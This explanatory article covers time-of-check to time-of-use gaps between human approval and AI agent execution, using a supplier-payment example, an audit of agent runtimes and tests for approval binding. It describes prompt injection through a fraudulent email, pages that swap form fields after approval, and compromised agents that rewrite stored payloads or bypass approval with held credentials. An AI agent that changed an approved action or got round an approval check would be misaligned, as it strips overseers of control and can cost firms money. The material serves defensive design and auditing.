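# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps between human approval and agent execution

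## What can change between approval and execution

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment interface, a code repository or a web browser. Many agents ask a person, called the approver, for permission before taking a consequential action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. The program that performs the action after approval, such as a bank's interface or a gateway in front of the agent's tools, is called the executing service.

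In computer security, a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between verifying something and acting on it, during which it can change. Approval steps have this gap because time passes between when the approver reviews an action and when the executing service performs it. The service can therefore do something the approver did not agree to, even when the approval is genuine.

### The race in file systems

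The problem is older than most of the software that suffers from it. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, trace the description back to McPhee in 1974. The textbook case comes from Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. A Unix program runs with administrator rights on behalf of an ordinary user and has to save data in one of that user's files. Because the program itself could write anywhere, it first asks the system whether the user could have written to the file unaided. Then it opens the file. An attacker gets in between:

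1. The program checks the path name `/tmp/X` and learns that the user may write to it.
2. The attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a link with the same name that leads to `/etc/passwd`, the system's password file.
3. The program opens `/tmp/X` and hands the user write access to the password file.

Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw. It is possible because Unix looks up a path name again at every use, so the name can lead to a different file each time. A file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file, always refers to that same file.

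Bishop and Dilger set out two conditions for an exploitable gap. There must be an interval between the check and the act that relies on it, and an attacker must be able to use that interval to change what the check established. Human approval meets the first condition by design, because the agent has to wait for a person. Developers can only limit what an attacker can change during the wait, or make a further check part of the act itself.

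Agents have these gaps even when no person is involved. For *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) hand-labeled 66 office tasks in which an agent makes at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. In one of their test environments, such calls were 1.70 seconds apart on average. A person who takes 40 minutes to answer an approval request makes the gap about 1,400 times as long.

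### The approval step, in order

Take a firm whose agent prepares supplier payments. At 10:00 the agent asks a finance clerk to approve a payment of EUR 4,850.00 to a supplier for invoice 1182. The clerk is in a meeting and answers at 10:40. The payload, meaning the complete set of parameters of the action, looks like this:

```
tool:       create_payment
amount:     4850.00
currency:   EUR
from:       the firm's operating account
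to:         the supplier's account, ending 3317
reference:  invoice 1182
template:   templates/supplier-eur.json
```

The last line names a file from which the firm's payment service, the executing service here, reads settings that the payload leaves out, such as whether a payment happens once or every month. The approval then takes six steps:

1. Propose: the model writes the call, and the software that runs the agent holds it back.
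2. Display: the application shows the clerk the payment. The payload from which it produces that screen is the reviewed payload.
3. Approve: the clerk reads the screen and clicks.
4. Store: the application records the answer alongside the paused run.
5. Resume: some process, perhaps on another machine, loads the paused run and continues it.
6. Execute: the payment service receives a call and sends the money.

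Common agent software follows this pattern closely. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, a tool call that needs review interrupts the run and returns a resumable state, which the application can store if the review might take a while. One of OpenAI's code samples writes the state to a file and loads it again, possibly in a different process. LangChain documents the same design for its agent framework, LangGraph, which saves the run when it pauses, can wait indefinitely, and finds the run again by an identifier.

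Both designs store the paused run before the clerk answers. The pending payment sits in a file or a database for the whole 40 minutes, and what runs at the end depends on what is stored there by then. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in popular frameworks. When LangGraph and another framework, Agno, resumed a run, they executed whatever arguments they found in storage, so anyone able to alter the stored run could swap the action and then send a bare "approve". Of the eight approval mechanisms whose behavior the researchers could measure on this point, four let something change the call after approval, three did not, and one did so only if the attacker could write to the session store.

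Storing and resuming a run can also lose the reviewer's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the CrewAI framework dropped approved work when it restored a run, and that four public workflows on the automation platform n8n carried out protected actions after the reviewer clicked Reject.

The gap also starts before the click. If the screen the clerk reads at 10:40 still shows the account details and balance from 10:00, the clerk is relying on facts that are 40 minutes old. An application that measures the gap from the click leaves out those 40 minutes, which are the longest part of the wait.

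### Four kinds of change

The payload can change after approval. By the time the payment service receives the call, the amount may have become 48,500.00, or another account may have replaced the one ending 3317. This can happen without an attacker. If the application has the model write the call again after the approval, the model may write it differently, for example by adding a late fee it has since found in an email. Binding addresses this by making an approval valid only for one payload or one stated range of payloads. The application usually does this by storing a digest of the payload, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.

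The payload can also stay exactly the same while something it refers to changes, as with path names in Unix. Suppose that at 10:25 a colleague edits `templates/supplier-eur.json` for another purpose and sets the frequency to monthly. The clerk approved one payment, but the firm has now set up twelve a year. A digest of the payload does not catch this because it covers the file's name but not its content.

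Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public software projects. In each, he picked a file that a reviewer might plausibly approve, such as a deployment script, and listed the other files that the run reads. Of the 542 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered anything in those lists, 296 (55%) left the approved file untouched. A check on the approved file alone would therefore have missed more than half of the relevant changes in these projects. The 55% doesn't estimate how often approvals become outdated, because Hossen chose projects whose files refer to one another and counted commits over months of history instead of changes during actual waits.

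Facts outside the payload can also change after approval. At 10:15 the supplier might issue a credit note that cuts the invoice to EUR 4,610.00. It might instead close the account ending 3317, and the firm would update its supplier records. Or another payment might empty the operating account. In each case the payment is wrong, even though the payload and the template are exactly as the clerk saw them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which the firm blocklists a vendor after someone has approved its invoice.

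*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests browser agents on web pages that change after the agent reads them. In one test, an agent told to buy a ticket for at most $600 sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 before the agent clicks. All 10 open-source agents failed on at least one kind of page change, and none reliably handled changed values or expired codes. No person approved anything in these tests; the agents relied on their own earlier look at the page.

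Freezing the payload does not protect against changes in the world after approval, because the frozen payload is then out of date. The executing service has to recheck the preconditions, which are the facts that must still hold when the action runs. Some of these facts can change slightly without harm, and the amount of change allowed is the tolerance. If a change exceeds the tolerance, the system asks the approver again.

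Finally, an approved action can run late or run twice. The agent's process might crash at 10:41 and restart a week later, after the finance department has paid the invoice by hand. Or the payment might go through, but the bank's reply gets lost and the agent tries again. Kodathala and colleagues found that in five frameworks, one approval led to two executions if somebody rolled the stored run back to an earlier point and resumed it. A validity window, which limits how long an approval can be used, guards against late execution. To prevent repeats, the executing service needs to recognize an approval or request it has already handled, using a value that occurs only once (a nonce) or an identifier that every retry repeats (an idempotency key).

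| What changes | On invoice 1182 | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| The payload | The amount becomes 48,500.00, or a different account replaces the one ending 3317 | Bind the approval to the reviewed payload |
| Something the payload refers to | The template now sets up a monthly payment | Bind the file's content as well as its name |
| The world | A credit note lowers the invoice; the supplier closes its account | Check preconditions again at execution; ask again beyond the tolerance |
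| The use of the approval | The payment runs a week late, or a retry pays twice | Validity window; nonce or idempotency key |

These defenses cannot replace one another. Even a perfect digest does not prevent a duplicate payment, and a one-use approval still allows one payment to a closed account.

### Accident and attack

Most of these changes can happen without an attacker. Hossen's 296 commits were normal development work, and the web pages that Jiang and colleagues examined included the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement that loads late can move under an agent's click. Almost any accurate comparison between what was approved and what is about to happen helps against accidental changes, wherever it runs. For example, the agent's own software could fetch the invoice again, find the credit note and stop.

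An attacker chooses what to change and when. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes an attack in which a web page shows a harmless recipient while the user reads the approval request, then rewrites a hidden form field after the click. The user approves a payment to Alice, but the money goes to a criminal's account.

This can happen to invoice 1182 even if the agent isn't malicious. At 10:20 an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details and a request to update any pending payment. A language model may follow instructions in text it reads, so the agent edits the payload. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. If the only safeguard is the agent checking whether it has approval for invoice 1182, the check at 10:40 passes despite the edit.

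A defense against attack has to assume that an attacker controls the agent. Such an agent can skip a comparison that runs inside its own process, rewrite a stored payload and its digest if it has write permission, and bypass the approval step entirely if it holds the password or access token for the bank. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes how agents created this last opening in software development. The person who approved a change used to hold the login that put it into effect. Now the agent's process may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without approval. The component that executes the action must therefore check the approval itself.

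Under Kodathala and colleagues' test, an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval is bound to exactly what executes. They built a gateway, designed to meet both conditions, that runs on a separate machine from the agent. The agent submits a call and receives only an identifier. The gateway shows the call to the approver, keeps its own copy and later runs that copy. If the agent returns with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

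In their scripted trials, attackers changed the arguments after approval, reused a spent approval, or redirected a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), a trick much like the one Bishop and Dilger described thirty years earlier. All three attacks worked every time against an approval that named only the run or session, and never against designs that bound the approval to the call. The approvers were simulated, but that matters less here than it would elsewhere because all three attacks begin after the approver has finished. The result depends on the gateway being the only way to move the money, and the threat model excludes an agent that finds a way around it.

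### Shortening the gap and closing it

The risk from accidental changes is roughly proportional to the time between the last check and the action, so it helps to act faster or to check again just before acting. Suppose a supplier record changes at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that it changes during a 40-minute wait is 1 − e^(−40/600), or about 6.4%. If the payment service checks the record again one second before it pays, the chance of missing a change falls to about 0.003%.

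Attackers don't make changes at random times, so that calculation doesn't apply to attacks. Tsafrir and colleagues describe an example from file systems. In 2004 Dean and Hu proposed defending against the race by having the program check and open the file many times, and proceed only if every round agreed. If an attacker wins one round with probability p, he wins K rounds with probability p^K, so at p = 0.1 seven rounds reduce his chance to one in ten million. A year later Borisov and colleagues defeated the scheme. They gave the program a long, convoluted path name that the system was slow to resolve, and tracked its progress to time each switch. This brought p close to 1, which kept p^K close to 1 as well, so the repeated checks gave little protection.

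Defenses for agents have so far mostly narrowed the gap rather than closed it. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into single operations, which cut the time between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But with all three of their defenses running together, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%, partly because their automatic detector missed most of the risky pairs. Jiang and colleagues have the browser record every change to the page while the agent is planning and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the exposure from seconds to around 100 milliseconds. They acknowledge that a gap remains because a program on the user's side cannot freeze a web page while it acts.

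To close the gap, the check and the act have to be atomic, meaning that they happen as a single step with no chance for another change in between. Whoever holds the data is best placed to do this. A bank already does it for the balance by testing for sufficient funds and debiting the account in one operation, so the clerk need not worry about an overdraft that appears at 10:39. The firm's payment service can do the same with its own records by paying invoice 1182 in a database transaction that goes through only if the supplier's entry is still the version the clerk saw. The service should also execute the same copy of the payload that it compared, because fetching another copy to run opens a new gap after the check.

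EffectMatch, a system by Zhang and colleagues, extends the transaction idea. It runs a database command inside an open transaction, compares the resulting changes with the approved ones, and then commits or undoes all of them. On twelve business tasks, it committed every run without a planted fault and rejected all 39 combinations of task and fault, each tried three times. The researchers created the faults themselves and used databases where changes could be held back before they were committed.

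Nobody can hold a payment to another bank open for inspection once the request has left, so EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends anything. If a crash then leaves it unclear whether the payment went out, the workflow stops until the outcome is known instead of paying again.

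## Checking whether an agent runs what was approved

Reading an approval step's code and configuration shows where the payload is stored while the run waits and who could alter it. Running the step against a fake payment service shows whether an altered payload gets through. Both checks are needed because a reader can miss a comparison that a library makes silently, and a tester covers only the approval routes they know about.

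### Tracing the payload

The best approach is to start at the code that sends the payment to the bank and trace its arguments back to their source. By 10:40, up to four copies of the payload for invoice 1182 may exist: one in the model's output, one behind the clerk's screen, one in the paused run, and one in the message that resumes the run. If the screen comes from one copy and the bank transfer from another, the reviewer has to find out what keeps the two identical.

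The next step is to find where the payload is stored until approval. LangGraph saves it through what LangChain calls a persistence layer, usually a database. In OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript version of its toolkit, the saved run contains both the pending call and the approval decisions, so anyone who can write to it can change both the payment and the record that the clerk approved it. Some applications store nothing on the server. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a basic mode for web applications in which the browser sends the whole message history back with the clerk's answer, and the server rebuilds the paused call from it. The server validates this history, but TanStack warns that it is still client input and that the mode doesn't guarantee the call will run only once.

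Then list who can change the waiting copy. Kodathala and colleagues sort the possibilities into three levels, which also work as a checklist:

- The approver edits the payload before approving it. This is legitimate, because the edited payload is what the approver agrees to.
- Somebody calls the documented interface that resumes a paused run. At the firm, this could be the approval page, a chat bot or any internal service with the right credentials.
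- Somebody writes directly to the store. Database administrators can do this, and so can the agent's own process if it saves its own runs.

In one of Microsoft's code samples, the request to the approver includes the function's name and arguments, but the reply that resumes the run includes only an approval identifier and a yes or no. This is safe if the server uses the identifier to look up a protected copy of the payment. If the server instead takes the arguments from a copy that others can edit, the clerk's approval applies to whatever that copy contains when the server reads it.

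If a longer answer contains its own amount or account, the server has to ignore those values or compare them with the approved ones. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, gives as its example of a TOCTOU gap a badly built application that authorizes the original transaction but executes one containing parameters from the authorizing request.

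The check also depends on what the stored approval records. Some products record approval of a tool but not the exact command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and LangChain's interrupt function among them. An approval that names only `create_payment` matches a payment of any amount to any account. OpenAI's toolkit also lets the approver accept a tool for the rest of a run. It saves that decision with the run, so the approval still applies if another process resumes the run days later. This is a standing grant, an approval that covers several future actions.

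By this point the trace should show which copy executes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design that makes this easy to establish. The system saves a snapshot of the complete call, including the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to, and runs that snapshot after approval, so the model has no chance to rewrite the call. The snapshot still needs protection, because anyone who can replace it controls what runs.

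An auditor should repeat the trace for every route to approval, such as a web page, a chat button or a test console. *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record from a software project built on the TYPO3 web publishing system, describes a case where one route was unprotected. The project compared a digest of what the reviewer had seen, but only in the code behind one approval page. Another interface, the Tool Playground, returned no digest, so nothing tied an approval given there to the version under review. Making the comparison in the function that every route calls would cover them all.

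### Running the tests

Testers should run the tests in an isolated copy of the system that cannot reach a real bank, with invented suppliers and account numbers. They should replace the language model with a stub, a small program that always proposes the same payment, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the approval step. They should also replace the bank with a mock ledger that records every payment it receives, and judge each test by the ledger, since an agent's own report of what it did can be wrong.

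If a person or a model will judge requests during the tests, the invented data should look realistic. When Kodathala and colleagues used language models as approvers, the models cited an obvious placeholder, such as a message body that read "report placeholder", in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests.

Two controls come before the other tests. In the first, the reviewer approves the payment unchanged, and the ledger should show exactly one payment of EUR 4,850.00. If it doesn't, a refusal in a later test may only mean that the step refuses everything. In the second, the payment is proposed again in a fresh run and the reviewer rejects it, and the ledger should show nothing new. The second control matters because some n8n workflows went ahead after the reviewer clicked Reject.

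| Test | Correct result on invoice 1182 |
|---|---|
| Change one argument after approval | The altered payment never reaches the ledger. The service refuses and asks the clerk again, or it pays EUR 4,850.00 from its own unaltered copy |
| Use the approval again | The ledger still shows one payment |
| Restore an older state of the run and resume it | The ledger still shows one payment |
| Let the approval pass its time limit | The ledger shows no payment, and the service asks the clerk again |

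The first test changes one field at a time and covers every field, including those the clerk's screen leaves out. A check that covers only the amount and the payee would miss a change to the template line. Each change is tested once in the message that resumes the run and once in the stored run. If the service refuses an altered message but pays from an altered store, its protection is only as good as the access controls on the database.

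When transaction data changes, OWASP recommends canceling any existing authorization or restarting the process, and investigating the change as an attack. Zhang and colleagues apply a broader rule in EffectMatch, where a change to the target, value, record revision, state or execution context invalidates the old approval. A tester can add these changes to the list, for example by approving a payment in one environment and resuming it in another.

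The second test is to try the used approval on the same payment, on a different payment, and in another session. If the service pays a different supplier, the approval does not specify enough about the payment. If it pays the same invoice twice, the service does not adequately record which approvals it has used. This test does not cover an agent that proposes the same payment again under a new identifier.

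The third test uses a copy of the run saved after the clerk clicks to approve the payment but before the payment is made. The tester lets the payment go through, then restores the copy and resumes it. The same thing happens in ordinary operation when a team restores a backup after a crash or returns to an earlier point to debug. The payment step fails the test if it records the approval as used only inside the run, because the restored copy predates that record. Keeping the list of used approvals in the executing service fixes this, because restoring the run cannot alter the list there.

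In the aging test, the tester moves the service's clock forward and tries an old approval, such as a click at 10:40 that the agent uses the next day, and an old request, which the clerk first answers a week later. LangGraph's pause has no built-in time limit, so an approval step built on it will fail this test unless the developer has added one. OWASP recommends that the server accept an authorization only within a limited period after asking for it.

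Somebody may also update the software during a long wait. If developers expect this, OpenAI advises them to save a version number with the paused run and keep the old version of the toolkit installed alongside the new one. This is worth testing by installing an update while an approval waits. The run should resume under the version in which the clerk approved it, or request approval again.

### The October 2026 audit

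Kodathala and colleagues published similar tests of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop and calls its tools, in October 2026. For nine of them, they wrote a separate test program and ran it in its own isolated environment with a stub model. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a live model, so they read its released code instead.

The results have twelve rows because CrewAI and AutoGen each have two, one for a general way to ask a person for input and one for a specific approval gate. The researchers could measure binding in eight rows. The other four are OpenClaw, the two general input features, and smolagents, which has no built-in approval mechanism.

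Three rows passed on binding because neither a caller of the resume interface nor a writer to the store could change what executed. One was partial because only the writer could change it, and four failed because the caller could. To test whether approvals were single-use, the researchers tried to reuse each one on the same call, on a different call, and after restoring an older run state.

| Runtime and version | Binding | Field left unbound | Approval after a rollback |
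|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | None found | Runs again |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | None found | Asks again for every call |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | None found | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Arguments in the session store | Runs again |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Arguments in the saved thread | Runs again |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Arguments in the saved thread | Runs again |
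| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Arguments in the message history the caller supplies | Runs again |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, approval gate | Fail, low severity | Arguments that a later hook can change | Asks again for every call |

The OpenAI toolkit ties each call's identifier to one payload in canonical form, a standard byte encoding that is the same for equal payloads. Suppose the clerk approves the paused payment of 4,850.00 to the supplier, but the call comes back with the same identifier and an amount of 48,500.00. The toolkit compares the two payloads and rejects the run because they differ. LangGraph and Agno make no such comparison, so they would send 48,500.00.

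The other two systems that pass do so differently. AutoGen's gate runs exactly the code that the approver accepted. The MCP kit implements the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. Its server keeps the arguments, sending only the question and receiving only the answer.

Kodathala and colleagues recommend repairing a failing runtime by tying the approval to a digest of every argument and executing the stored call, ignoring any version the agent submits later. An application developer can add this without waiting for a new release. With LangGraph or Agno, the application computes the digest when it produces the clerk's screen, keeps it with the executing service, and compares it with the arguments just before the call. With Google ADK, the digest has to be kept outside the session store, because anyone who can write to that store could replace both the digest and the arguments.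 With Pydantic AI, the server should load the pending call from its own record instead of the caller's history. With CrewAI, which runs functions called hooks before a tool call, the gap closes if the approval comes after every hook that can alter the arguments.

Passing a binding check doesn't establish that the approver saw what they were approving. In a separate experiment with MCP, the researchers had a server request approval for two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another. The two requests were identical byte for byte because the server's message left out the amount and the account, and both payments went through after an "accept".

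The five runtimes that executed an approved call twice after a rollback did so because the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own. The OpenAI toolkit is one of them, so it would block an altered payment to the supplier but could still make the correct payment twice. The CrewAI and AutoGen gates passed this test because they require a new approval for every call, which interrupts the approver more often.

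The researchers also found no runtime that produced an approval record a third party could verify. The runtimes save approvals as unsigned flags. If an auditor asks whether the clerk approved invoice 1182, the firm can show a database field marked approved, but anyone with write access could have set it. A signature over the payload, made with a key that only the clerk controls, would fix this. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard, proposes a portable record of this kind. The researchers based this finding on reading the runtimes' interfaces, and they left such judgments out of their counts.

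The code should stop an action if it cannot save the approval record, even if the record is unsigned. In the TYPO3 project, the code logged a warning when it failed to save an approval and then carried on, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had allowed it.

The audit describes documented features as shipped. A team may have closed the gap in a runtime that failed by letting only one trusted service resume runs, and careless integration can open a gap in a runtime that passed. The audit used a stub model, so its results show what the software permits once a call has changed, but not how often live models or attackers change one. The four failures in eight rows are therefore not a failure rate for deployed agents. The binding tests altered only the call itself, so they did not cover changes such as an edited template or a closed supplier account.

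Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for three proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run them. Other researchers have reported post-approval substitution in released products, and *Approval Laundering* (2026) examines such failures in a coding agent. The audit is a preprint, and Kodathala and colleagues propose their own gateway, which gives them a reason to look hard for faults in other systems. They have released their test programs and raw results, so readers can rerun the audit.

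### A fault that outlasted its published range

Arun Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, had already reported post-approval substitution in versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 of Agno's AgentOS. Kodathala and colleagues ran one test program against versions 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest they measured. All three executed changed arguments when a run resumed through the documented remote interface, so upgrading from 3.0.9 to either later version would not have removed the fault.

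The two Agno 3.0 releases ran the same approved call twice. Version 3.1.3 ran it once, but restoring an older run state still made the call run again. The researchers did not contact Agno's maintainers, and later releases may behave differently.

A published range lists the versions that somebody found to be vulnerable, so the next version number is not evidence of a fix. In all three releases, the unbound field on invoice 1182 would be the arguments in the saved thread. A team can automate the controls and the four tests with a stub model and a mock ledger, and repeat them each time it upgrades the runtime.

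## Deciding which changes need a fresh approval

An approval step that passes the substitution test requires a fresh approval whenever a payment changes. This stops an altered payment of EUR 48,500.00, but it also stops one that has grown by EUR 20 because the supplier added a shipping charge. If clerks have to approve every trivial change, they may start clicking without reading. A firm can let some changes through without a fresh approval, but it has to choose them in advance because the payment service can only apply existing rules.

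Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping destination. He argues that the approval should lapse if the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially. That is a reasonable policy, but a program cannot test for "materially", so somebody has to replace the word with a list of fields and numeric thresholds.

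### Sorting the fields

A field is fixed if the approval holds only for the value the approver saw. It is bounded if the approval covers a stated range of values, and free if the agent may change it without asking.

A field can have a range of acceptable values only if a small change in its value always has a small effect. Amounts and dates can have ranges, but accounts and currencies cannot. Paying €4,851.00 instead of €4,850.00 costs the firm one extra euro, whereas an account number with one wrong digit may belong to a stranger.

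| Field on invoice 1182 | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Fixed | Another tool does something else |
| Amount | Bounded | Small differences cost little |
| Currency | Fixed | The amount has no meaning without it |
| From, to | Fixed | No account is "close" to the right one |
| Reference | Fixed | The firm uses the invoice number to spot duplicates |
| Template | Fixed, including its content | It decides how often the payment happens |
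| Internal note, if the firm adds one | Free, up to a set length | Only the firm's bookkeepers read it |

Few fields can safely change without a fresh approval. If a payment's note appears on the supplier's bank statement, the agent could leak information through it. If another program reads the note, for example to speed up payments marked "urgent", changing it can affect how the payment is handled. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built lets only amounts (up to a cap) and free text (up to a maximum length) vary under a standing grant. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed.

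Any field that nobody has classified should count as fixed. Otherwise, an update to the payment interface could add an optional field that the agent can fill in freely. The gateway is stricter and refuses any argument that the tool's declaration doesn't list. It also accepts only one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, so an agent can't get past a check on the sum by sending an `amount` of 10000 with a `total` of −10000. A cap on the amount only works if the check and the payment service read the amount from the same field.

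### Four changes to one invoice

Suppose the firm lets the amount on an approved invoice rise by 2% or EUR 25, whichever is lower, and fall by up to 10%. Every other field except the note is fixed. For invoice 1182, 2% is EUR 97, so the EUR 25 limit applies. The payment service may pay from EUR 4,365.00 to EUR 4,875.00 without a new approval from the clerk.

| Change after approval | New payment | Result |
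|---|---|---|
| EUR 20 shipping surcharge | EUR 4,870.00 | The service pays |
| 2% discount for early payment | EUR 4,753.00 | The service pays |
| Currency changes to pounds | GBP 4,850.00 | The service asks the clerk again |
| Supplier sends a new bank account | EUR 4,850.00 to another account | The service asks the clerk again |

The clerk has accepted every amount in the range in advance, but that doesn't show that the firm owes any of them. Before paying EUR 4,870.00, the service should find the surcharge on a revised invoice. Otherwise, a faulty agent could round every payment up to the limit.

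The currency change shows why the service has to compare more than the number. Both payments are for 4,850.00, but the one in pounds costs the firm more. The service could convert the amount to euros and apply the same range, but the result would depend on the exchange rate at that moment. Asking the clerk is simpler and should rarely be necessary.

Approving the payment again is not enough when a supplier's bank account changes. If the new details came from a fraudulent email, the second request will show the criminal's account, and the number will look normal. The screen should show the old and new accounts together, and the clerk should call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had on file.

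### Setting the tolerance

An absolute tolerance is a fixed sum, such as EUR 25, while a percentage tolerance grows with the approved amount. The table shows how far a payment can rise under each tolerance and under the lower of the two.

| Approved amount | 2% | EUR 25 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 50 | EUR 1.00 | EUR 25.00 | EUR 1.00 |
| EUR 4,850 | EUR 97.00 | EUR 25.00 | EUR 25.00 |
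| EUR 50,000 | EUR 1,000.00 | EUR 25.00 | EUR 25.00 |

A 2% tolerance is too tight for the small invoice and too loose for the large one. At EUR 50, a fee of EUR 1.20 is enough to interrupt the clerk. At EUR 50,000, the agent can add EUR 1,000 without a fresh approval. The absolute tolerance is too loose for the small invoice, because it would let the EUR 20 surcharge through even though that raises a EUR 50 invoice by 40%.

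Using the lower of the two limits removes both expensive cases. The percentage limit applies up to EUR 1,250, where 2% equals EUR 25, and the absolute limit applies above that. Small invoices would still need a fresh approval for very small increases. The firm can fix this by adding a minimum, so that the tolerance is 2% but never less than EUR 2 or more than EUR 25. The EUR 50 invoice could then rise to EUR 52 without a fresh approval.

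A firm can choose the cap by assuming that every payment will use all of it. At 400 payments a month, a EUR 25 cap could cost the firm up to EUR 10,000 monthly. Because the payee is fixed, this money would go to suppliers, not an outside thief. But a supplier that learns the cap could add EUR 24 to every invoice, so it is worth keeping a running total of these increases for each supplier.

A one-sided tolerance requires a new approval only when the terms get worse for the person who approved them. Token exchanges use such a limit on price movements, which they call slippage. A buyer is worse off if the price rises, and a seller if it falls. Some fields have no safe direction, since ordering fewer machines than planned, for example, may be as harmful as ordering too many.

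Even a buyer should set a lower limit on the amount. If a misplaced decimal point turns the payment into EUR 48.50, a rule with only an upper limit accepts it, and the supplier receives 1% of what the firm owes. A discount can also come with conditions, such as a one-year contract. The service should then ask for approval again even if the amount is within the range, because the firm would be agreeing to a term the clerk never saw.

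Even if a firm's own software allows small changes to an approved payment, its bank may need a new approval code, because European rules on payment authentication allow no change to the amount or payee after the payer has approved them.

### Measuring from the approved value

A small tolerance becomes a large one if the software measures each change from the previous amount. Suppose the service accepts a 2% increase on invoice 1182 and then stores the new amount as the approved one. After ten such increases, the payment is EUR 5,912.12, almost 22% more than the clerk approved.

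This mistake is easy to make with recurring bills, where last month's payment is the obvious comparison. A monthly bill that rises by 2% each time is 26.8% higher after a year. The service should calculate the limit once, at approval, and store it as a number next to the approved payload. For invoice 1182, that number is EUR 4,875.00, and later changes don't affect it.

Drift can also add up across fields. If the unit price and the quantity may each rise by 2%, the total can rise by 4.04%, so the total needs its own limit. When the clerk approves a higher amount, that amount can become the new reference. The screen should still show the original figure, because a clerk who sees five small increases one at a time may never notice their sum.

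### Exact approvals, bounded approvals and standing grants

An exact approval covers one payload. A bounded approval covers one action whose fields may vary within limits, like the invoice rule above. A standing grant covers several actions. Each step from exact to standing saves the approver some work but increases the harm a mistaken approval can do.

| Approval | What the agent may do | Most that one mistaken click can cost |
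|---|---|---|
| Exact | Pay EUR 4,850.00 once | EUR 4,850.00 |
| Bounded | Pay the supplier once, up to EUR 4,875.00 | EUR 4,875.00 |
| Standing grant | Pay the supplier up to 12 times this year, at most EUR 4,875.00 each time and EUR 50,000.00 in total | EUR 50,000.00 |

Exact approvals suit actions that are rare, large or hard to undo. Bounded approvals suit actions where one number may change while the clerk is away. Standing grants make sense for repeated payments to a known payee if they limit the number of uses, the total amount and the period. In OpenAI's toolkit, when a clerk approves a tool for the rest of a run, the agent can change any field in later calls to that tool without a fresh approval.

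### How AP2 states limits

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases that software agents make for people. It supports exact, bounded and standing approvals. Google announced it in September 2025, and the current version, v0.2, adds purchases made while the user is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that v0.2 is a pre-release version, which Google published as it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will develop the payment specifications further.

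Authorizations in AP2 are called mandates. The merchant uses a checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the money use a payment mandate to see what the agent may pay. The documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks these mandates, includes a warning that press coverage of v0.1 described a different set, called intent, cart and payment mandates.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes closed mandates, which cover one finished purchase, from open mandates, which state the conditions a purchase must meet. If the user is present, they see the finished purchase and approve a closed mandate, which is an exact approval. If the user will be away, the process has four steps:

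1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a trusted screen shows them to the user for approval. No language model may run this screen. The signed open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use it.
2. The agent finds a suitable purchase, and the merchant signs the finished order.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of that order, and presents it together with the open mandate.
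4. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions. The provider of the payment credentials, and the card network where there is one, check the payment. They must do this in deterministic code, even if they use language models elsewhere.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the conditions on payments, which it calls constraints. The main ones are:

| Constraint | The payment passes if |
|---|---|
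| Amount range | The currency matches and the amount lies between the minimum, if there is one, and the maximum |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list |
| Execution date | The date falls within the stated period |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the limit |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones comes to no more than the maximum |

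In the documentation's example, the user grants a one-hour mandate to spend up to USD 200.00 at one merchant. Thirteen seconds later, the agent closes it with a USD 199.00 purchase. An open mandate like this one is a bounded approval, but adding the recurrence and budget constraints makes it a standing grant.

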